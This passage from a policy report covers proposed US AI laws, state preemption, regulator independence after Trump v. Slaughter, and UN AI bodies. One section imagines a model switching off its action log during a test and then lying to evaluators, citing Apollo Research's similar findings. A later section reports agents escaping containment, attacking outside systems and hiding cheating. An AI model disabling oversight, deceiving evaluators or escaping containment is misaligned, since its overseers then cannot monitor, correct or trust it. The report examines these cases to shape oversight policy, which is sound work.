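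AI that does AI research could make a fixed timetable of checks too slow to be useful. Suppose a company takes four months to build each new model, and AI research assistants cut this to two. An evaluator that reports every six months would produce one report for every three models. The FRONTIER Act lets evaluators report more often and requires a new report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds, but someone must first notice the change.

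Congress could require every developer to observe a pause like Anthropic's 14 days before using a new model for research. In the example, this would lengthen each cycle from about 60 days to 74, so the company would build roughly five models a year instead of six. The slowdown would be modest, and the pause would mainly give evaluators two weeks with each model before it influenced its successor. A limit on the computing used for training would slow development more directly, but developers could partly offset it with more efficient methods.

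Supporters of such limits share Amodei's fear that research done by AI will outpace human understanding. Blocking a release would then do little, because the models would already be dangerous inside the company. Opponents say that the same AI systems also look for security flaws and ways to control AI, so a pause would delay safety work too. A law could exempt safety research, but officials would struggle to tell it apart from other research, since a method for making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product.

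A limit on internal research would also be difficult to check. Product launches are public, but to check internal research, inspectors would need to know which model had written which piece of code. A waiting period is probably the easiest rule to check, because company computers record when a model ran and who used it. That makes it a better first step than a numerical limit on the "rate of progress", which nobody yet knows how to measure.

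The bill by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 similarly called for a prohibition until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement.

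The best argument for banning superintelligence is that if it could permanently escape human control, a regulator that waited for evidence of harm would have no second chance. The main difficulty is deciding when the ban applies. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, so a ban based on ability could come too late. A ban based on computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Like any long slowdown, a ban would also need other countries to do the same.

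### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is fully in force and a very large developer is preparing to release a new model. On 1 June, during a test, the model switches off a program that records its actions, then tells the evaluators that it didn't. In December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research reported similar behavior in staged tests, where several leading models disabled oversight and one of them usually denied it when questioned.

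The FRONTIER Act counts deception by an AI model as a critical safety incident only if it occurs "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models has almost the same exception for evaluations.

The exception does not apply if the company was testing the model's knowledge of chemistry and the deception came as a surprise. If the deception also showed a materially increased risk, the company would have 72 hours to report it, starting when it had good reason to believe this. If the company understood what had happened straight away, the Under Secretary and any state attorney general who had signed up for these reports would receive one by 4 June.

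The commerce secretary would then decide whether to act. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject that official's advice, and could skip advance notice to the company if the danger were too urgent. A provisional order could stop the model on 4 June, or earlier if the company reported sooner. The company would have until 14 June to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case by 14 July. If the secretary took until that deadline, five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed on 19 July. The company could not ask a court to decide whether the order was lawful under the Act until the final order was issued.

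If the company had designed the test to see whether the model would deceive people, the 72-hour rule would not apply, however alarming the result. The company's licensed evaluator could ask to see the test, and if the evaluator concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't expressly require the company to tell the evaluator about the result. If the evaluator missed it, the government might first learn of it from the report the company must publish when it releases the model. The public version could leave out sensitive parts, though the Under Secretary would get the full text.

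The exception is reasonable because developers run many tests in which they try to make a model misbehave, and more inventive tests find more failures. If developers had to report every failure to the government within three days, officials would get more reports than they could handle, and companies might run easier tests. But a company is also most likely to discover that a model deceives people through deliberate tests. Congress could keep most of the benefit of the exception by requiring a report whenever such a result made the developer change its safeguards or reconsider a release, or should have done so under its own framework.

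The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. A model that lied once in a test might not meet that description, but one that had deceived its developer and could also carry out a major cyberattack might. Whether officials heard about the test in time would again depend on how the final text defined an incident. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could avoid the gap in the FRONTIER Act by omitting or narrowing the exception.

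Under Schiff's approach, a monitor inside the company might know about the deception on 1 June, whatever the purpose of the test, and could report it without waiting for the company to decide that it was an incident. But evaluating and reporting do not stop a model, so someone with legal authority would have to act on the report. Monitors would be much more useful alongside an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which depends on the secretary hearing about a danger early enough.

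### What would happen to state laws?

Disagreement over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has held up AI legislation more than any disagreement about testing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked for a proposal for a national law that would override conflicting state ones. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

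California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

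The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, but has no end date. States could not put new obligations on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws on fraud or negligence. State attorneys general could also sue to collect many of the federal penalties. The change won over some critics. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that the narrower preemption and the strong auditing rules should "inspire confidence". ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is less favourable.

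A court might read the word "new" to mean that the clause protects the laws California, New York and Illinois already have, or that it covers any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. Congress could settle which reading is correct by adding a sentence.

The SAFE AI Act would let states demand more than the federal minimum. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, also wants to leave Utah and other states room for their own safeguards. The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's would both override some state laws, but Anthropic has admitted that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

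Companies have a reasonable case for a single rule. A frontier model is the same in every state, and a developer can't sensibly run a different safety programme for each. Different deadlines also add work, since California gives a developer 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives it 72 hours. But the burden looks small so far, because the state laws resemble one another and a company can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests or their own approval before release.

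The argument for letting states regulate AI is that they have acted while Congress has not, and that they can try out rules Congress may later copy, as the FRONTIER Act did with much of California's law. For ordinary frontier safety duties, one good federal law would probably be better than several state laws, but a weak federal law that displaced them could leave the public less protected than it is now.

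The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the licensed evaluators would come later still. If a court held that the clause covered existing laws, California could lose its power to enforce its own framework requirement months before a federal one replaced it, even if the federal rules eventually proved strong. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

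## Who would run a US regulator, and how independent could it be?

A regulator can come under the influence of the president who appoints its leaders or of the companies it regulates. Congress used to limit a president's influence by protecting commissioners from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed that protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably from most agencies that make or enforce rules for private companies. Congress has more freedom to limit the companies' influence, but an AI regulator would still need their expertise, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model work for a developer.

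### One head or a board?

Congress has often put a board in charge of a regulator, starting with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. The FTC is typical. The president nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

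Protected terms slow policy changes. Suppose an AI commission had five members serving five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A new president who could not dismiss any members would not have appointed a majority until the third year. If the agency instead had a single head whom the president could dismiss, its policy could change within days of the inauguration.

A single head can also act faster than a board in an emergency and is easier to blame for a mistake. But a board's minority members see the same evidence as the majority and can publish their objections. These objections would be especially useful for AI, because so much of the evidence is secret. If a commissioner who had read the classified test results objected to a decision, outsiders would at least know that the decision was open to doubt.

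### When can a president dismiss a regulator?

The modern law on the president's power to fire officials starts with *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Supreme Court upheld the firing, reasoning that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

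Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of the reasons listed in the statute. The Court held that the dismissal was unlawful. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning closer to the work of a court or a legislature than to the president's. Congress relied on this decision when it set up dozens of other commissions.

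*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) narrowed the exception. The bureau had a single director with a five-year term, and the Court held that the president must be able to dismiss a single director at will. Congress could still protect two groups from being dismissed at will: members of expert boards that did not wield substantial executive power, and some junior officials with limited duties. At that point, a board still looked legally safer than a single director for an AI regulator.

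In March 2025, Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies for penalties. He called these executive powers and concluded that the president must control the people who use them. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

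An AI regulator with the powers described in the previous section would do the same kinds of things. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the decision rules out an AI commission whose members the president cannot remove at will. Such a commission was a popular idea, and the "independent oversight body" that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 might well have been one.

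The Federal Reserve is the main exception, but that probably wouldn't help an AI commission. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a guide for lawmakers, reads this as upholding the governors' protection from removal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, says the Court ruled more narrowly, finding that the administration had not let her argue her case. On either reading, the Fed's special position comes from its resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI commission has no similar precedent.

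A good democratic argument for the *Slaughter* decision is that an official who can take a widely used product off the market should answer to somebody voters can remove. The decision may also improve agencies' rules. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) notes that independent agencies were largely exempt from the White House's review of new regulations, and that the analysis behind their rules tended to be weaker.

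Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had deliberately kept some decisions out of partisan control. Events in 2026 lend some support to that argument in the case of AI. Wilf-Townsend points to the export-control order against Anthropic's models, which arrived on a Friday evening and, by the company's account, contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. He also worries about the reverse, a president protecting a favoured company from rules that its rivals have to follow.

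Sources disagree about how much has changed. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* predicts only a minor increase in presidential power, because presidents already chose the members and leaders of these boards. The FTC's own history partly supports this. Trump named a new chair on his first day, and when the Biden-era chair resigned a few weeks later, he could have had a Republican majority without firing anyone. The firings removed the opposition. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the FTC now has only Republican members, and rules on party balance do not stop a president from leaving the other seats empty.

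Congress would also find it hard to withdraw a regulator's powers later. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that the vast powers Congress gave to independent agencies now pass to the president. The president would probably veto any bill to take them back. Lawmakers who give an AI regulator broad powers in 2027 should therefore assume that every later president will have them too, whatever their views on AI.

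### What Congress could still build

Congress can still require Senate confirmation and set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts. The Congressional Research Service also suggests voting rules. If a decision needed four votes out of five and no party could hold more than three seats, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree.

The president could undermine this plan by dismissing the members who objected. That might leave the board with too few members to act, as happened to the National Labor Relations Board for most of 2025. Under a licensing law, a board that could not act would block every new model because it could not approve any, but it would block none under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers release models unless officials intervene. A statute that relied on voting rules would need to name somebody who could act in the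 board's place.

A body that only investigates may have more protection. Roberts contrasted law enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which merely help Congress legislate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, looks like a good candidate for this exception.

On 31 October 2026, a federal judge held that members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) do wield executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Trump had fired one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 in an email that gave no reason. Brown's lawyers, from Democracy Forward, stressed the board's role in investigating accidents and writing reports. The NTSB also decides appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, so an AI board without that duty might fare better in court. This is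 only one trial judge's ruling, but the room left for investigators is also narrow according to the National Law Review.

The safest place for an independent investigator is probably Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, belongs to Congress, and its head serves for 15 years and cannot be fired by the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official under Congress's control cannot carry out the laws, so a regulator could not be placed there. But an AI investigation office in Congress could publish findings that the White House disliked. If a company refused to cooperate, the office would probably have to ask a committee for a subpoena.

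An investigator that cannot impose rules may wait decades for its recommendations to be adopted, as the NTSB did with automatic train controls. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board called for controls that could stop a train when the driver made a mistake. Congress required them only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020. The transportation secretary must, however, answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress could copy this modest requirement for AI.

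### An office inside the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary appoint the head of an AI office. This is quicker than building a new agency, but the Senate would not vote on the appointment. Congress might try to protect the official from dismissal, since *Slaughter* did not settle whether officers who work under a department head can have such protection. However, the older decisions mostly favour protection for officers with limited duties, and it is doubtful whether they would cover one who writes rules for an industry. Even a protected official would leave the most important decisions to the secretary.

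The department's existing testing office, CAISI, shows how exposed such an office can be. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after about three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the office, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this reporting arrangement could bring the office more money and attention.

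This complicates the plan in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, by Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. Freedman wants CAISI and licensed private testers to establish what a model can do, and elected officials to decide what to do about it. Separating the two is sensible, but his plan depends on CAISI publishing what it finds. A law could require CAISI to publish its findings by a fixed date, with secret details removed, and let the private testers send their reports to Congress as well.

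The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because a 1954 law required it both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to license the reactors. At public hearings on emergency reactor cooling in 1972, some experts from the commission's own staff and laboratories questioned whether its safety criteria were strict enough. In 1974, Congress split the commission, assigning regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moving research and promotion to another agency.

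The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Moving an AI office out of Commerce would remove a conflicting duty, but the office would also need new leaders and some new staff. If Congress leaves the office in Commerce, it could at least state in the statute that the office's job is safety and not the growth of the industry.

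### Who should pay for it?

A regulator that depends on annual appropriations can lose its budget when Congress or the president turns against it. Charging the companies it regulates avoids that problem. Raising $100 million a year from five developers would require an average of $20 million from each, or 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion. However, companies that pay for their regulator may want something in return.

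The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example. Since 1992 drug makers have paid it fees, which now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its work on human medicines. In exchange, the agency agreed to review deadlines, and it now aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Patients get good drugs sooner, but the deadlines may also have led to some hasty approvals. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the researchers published corrections, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

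The terms attached to an AI regulator's fees would matter more than the fees themselves. The law should fix the amount, so that companies can't bargain over it every few years as drug makers do. The law should also let the regulator extend a deadline when a test gives a worrying result.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell later asked in "An FDA for AI?" (2024) whether the FDA's whole approach would suit AI. They defined approval regulation as a rule that makes a licence depend on required experiments, and thought it fit frontier models poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, because a developer can keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can list all the possible harms in advance, and some could spread far beyond the people who chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell thought governments should first learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests,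 though they did not reject approval regulation for AI.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a longer study from the same month, was more favourable. It called for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, though it also listed preparations that should come first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, emphasises a different part of the FDA's design: companies obey the agency because it controls their access to the market. This gives it an advantage over a regulator that relies on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense, but it doesn't settle what to test.

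More recently, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is still no settled science of assessing frontier models. They propose certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, rather than one version of a model, because models change quickly. This partly answers the objection about defining the product, but it gives the public a weaker assurance.

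#### A private regulator under public supervision

Their article responds to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator that oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would pay for the body, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

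Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and that David Sacks preferred it to direct regulation by the government. A private body could pay market salaries and change its tests quickly, and a president would find it harder to fire its staff. But the president can now dismiss members of the SEC, which would reportedly supervise the new body too, so the body would be less politically independent than it looks.

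FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but didn't use it in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

An AI version of FINRA could be easier to capture, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an AI body might have six. If one of six equal contributors withdrew, the body would lose a sixth of its income and its access to one of the world's most advanced models. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models, and paying for writing standards entirely with money from outside the industry. Only a statute could make either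 arrangement secure.

The Constitution also limits what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision when it uses government power. A private AI body could therefore test models and recommend blocking them, but a public official would have to be able to review a block before it took effect. Hassabis runs one of the companies the body would examine, so he shouldn't have much say in its design.

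### How to hire experts without serving their old employers

CAISI lost its first choice of director for 2026 because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. The office tests Anthropic's models, so there was reason to be careful. But barring everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude most of the people who know how to do the job.

A better rule is to bar staff from decisions about their former employers and require them to sell their shares in AI companies. If a regulator had 20 evaluators, four from each of five developers, 16 could still work on a review of any one of those developers. The head of the agency can't step aside so easily, because the job involves decisions about every company, so there is a case for stricter rules for that position.

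Higher pay would make recruitment easier. Most federal experts cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, though Congress lets bank regulators and the SEC pay more.

In a 2013 study of a Mexican public programme, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi offered a salary a third higher at randomly chosen recruitment sites than at the others. The higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less interested in public service. A raise of that size would still leave a federal evaluator earning far less than a counterpart with shares in a leading developer. But Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind, so a US regulator may not need to match the companies' pay if the work is interesting and the institution is stable.

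Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the government, bring in current knowledge, but the borrowed experts expect to return to their employers. Federal law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to agencies, but it doesn't let ordinary companies do so. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers' engineers help build shared testing tools, which would keep them away from judgements about particular models. Similarly, aircraft makers and airlines have long sent specialists to help with NTSB investigations, but they may not send lawyers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. There is little direct evidence on whether secondments bias regulators, so dividing the work this way seems a sensible precaution.

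Evidence is mixed on whether officials who later leave for industry are more lenient toward it while in government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that SEC lawyers who went on to defend companies had, on average, been tougher while in government, perhaps to show their skill. An AI evaluator's job is closer to a patent examiner's, since both judge technical work by possible future employers.

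That is an argument for a cooling-off period before officials can work for companies they oversaw. The general federal rules mostly restrict former officials from lobbying their old agency, and do not stop them from taking such jobs. A stricter rule bars senior bank examiners for a year from working for a bank they recently supervised. Congress could apply the same rule to AI evaluators and to monitors stationed inside companies. A ban on working for any developer would be too broad, since it could leave specialists with almost nowhere to work and deter good applicants.

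The Gujarat pollution study gives better evidence for having the government assign evaluators, but companies and their allies will probably resist. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies paid by the issuers of securities had rated bad investments as safe. After the crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to issuers. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. If Congress wants assigned evaluators for AI, it should require them in the statute rather than leave the choice to a later rule.

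Whistleblowers can reveal what an evaluator misses. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees exposed 41% of the large corporate frauds they studied in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. They attributed much of the difference to a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from fraud against the government. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays between 10% and 30% of the penalties. At the same rates, a $30 million fine on an AI developer would bring a whistleblower between $3 million and $9 million, which might make up for a lost career.

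Whistleblower rewards work only when there is a fine to share, and so far few AI safety rules carry one. The law should therefore protect employees from being fired for reporting a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's 2025 law does this for some employees who work on safety incidents. A federal law should also let employees report directly to the relevant committees of Congress, since the president can now fire the head of any regulator that might otherwise receive the report.

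## What has the United Nations done about AI so far?

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. The General Assembly has also adopted several resolutions on AI, and the Security Council has debated it repeatedly. None of these steps requires companies to test their AI models or governments to make them do so.

### The first debates and resolutions

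The UN's early work on AI was mostly about ethics. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on subjects such as privacy and bias.

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023 but did not adopt any measures. Britain held the presidency that month, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked for a new UN body on AI and for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members that governments should not leave AI development to private companies alone.

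The Council met on AI again on 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 19 speeches at the 2024 meeting. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the 2025 debate. Guterres repeated his request for a weapons treaty there, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. These meetings produced no binding decision on AI either.

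The Security Council's debates on AI did show that the subject can get onto its agenda without a dispute. The 2025 debate took place under the Council's general item on maintaining international peace and security, and the president declared the agenda adopted as soon as the meeting opened, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Any member could have objected and forced a vote, as Russia did over human rights in Syria in 2018.

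The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, in March 2024. The United States wrote it, and more than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, for example by having developers test systems before and after release. China led a second resolution, 78/311, in July 2024, with American support. It calls on richer countries to help poorer ones build AI expertise and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote.

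Both are only recommendations, and both leave out military uses. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, which mainly asked for states' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

### A report that stopped short of an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the UN AI Advisory Body, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups but served as individuals. The report presents the majority view, and no member had to endorse all of it. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. This was its main reason for wanting the UN involved.

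Besides the panel, dialogue and standards exchange, the Advisory Body recommended a network of training centres, a fund for countries that lack computing power, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office close to the Secretary-General. It considered a full international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

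The Advisory Body did not define how serious the risks would have to be to justify an agency, so in practice the decision is a political one. Supporters can now argue that the 2026 attacks by AI agents on outside companies were serious enough, and opponents can answer that those attacks did little lasting damage.

Governments took up the two least demanding recommendations within days. On 22 September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and starting a dialogue on its governance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, says all 193 member states adopted the Compact. That is formally correct because there was no vote on the final text, but Russia had tried to amend the package and distanced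 itself from the result. The Compact is a political promise that no court or UN body can enforce.

Governments took another eleven months to agree on the design of the panel and dialogue. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution created the two bodies and told the Secretary-General to get them started.

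### How the Scientific Panel works

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selects them through an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Yoshua Bengio is one of them.

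The Panel's main duty is to publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, based on existing research. It can also issue shorter briefs. The resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the members can tell governments how likely a danger seems but not which laws to pass. Military AI is outside the Panel's remit.

More than 2,600 people applied for the appointments. When Guterres put his list to the General Assembly in February 2026, 117 states voted for it and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Two others abstained and 72 did not vote. The United States objected that the UN should not govern AI, but it could not stop the appointments.

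*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a quite different design for the Panel. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would have been supported by four working groups. A council of 40 member states would have sat above them, able to change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote. The design was meant to keep the science free of vested interests while giving governments a reason to accept the findings.

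The Assembly did roughly the opposite on both points. It set up no council of states to edit the report, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot remove it. But employees of AI companies and governments can be members if they declare the conflict of interest. Keeping states from editing the report seems to me the more valuable protection, because a single powerful state could do a lot of damage in a negotiation over wording, while an employee of one company would be only one of 40 members.

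The Panel presented its first, preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, about five months after the Assembly appointed the members. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objected that the report does not establish the Panel's independence. The rules give some support to this objection, because governments can nominate candidates and members may keep their jobs in industry. The Panel could partly answer it by publishing the members' declarations of interest and explaining how they choose which studies to rely on.

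A harder problem is that the Panel has no right to see companies' unpublished information. In the example of the model that may help an amateur make a virus, the Panel could summarise published research but could not require the developer to share its internal test results. Even a panel with no industry members would depend on what the companies chose to release.

The Panel may be more useful on subjects that the companies neglect. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a brief the Panel published on 22 November about helping countries build AI expertise. In it, the Panel points out that models work much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommends that countries test models in their own languages, which most countries could do without a developer's permission.

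### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, one of them mostly about risks, but the Assembly approved only one meeting a year. The Assembly also decided that the meeting would end with a summary by the two co-chairs, so governments do not have to negotiate a text and the result binds nobody.

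The first one took place in Geneva in July 2026, next to a large AI conference run by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. According to Stokel-Walker, it drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. He presumably meant discussions outside the UN, since every member state could have voted on the Assembly's resolutions. Even so, more than two-thirds of the delegations were new to such discussions, and no other AI forum has had that reach.

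The meeting produced modest practical results. France, Spain and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, formed a coalition on child safety at a recent dialogue. The UN's telecommunication agency launched a commission with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. Neither step put limits on frontier models. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists and that the task now is to act on it.

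Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped negotiate the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the companies keep asking governments to work together on AI safety but have not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of it. He said this two days before three of the companies' chief executives addressed the Security Council.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

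France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting for the 23rd, when many world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, presided. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites Security Council Report's view that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Earlier debates had covered a wide range of topics, including disinformation and drones.

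The summer's accidents explain the change. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in its own investigation. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at the software library RubyGems in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

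Bengio spoke first. He told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, attacked other computers and changed their answers to hide cheating. He called on countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. He also wanted frontier AI to be licensed. He said the companies' own choices had produced the competition that they claim prevents them from slowing down.

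Dario Amodei, speaking by video, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what he asked for:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that others are keeping their commitments
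- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security

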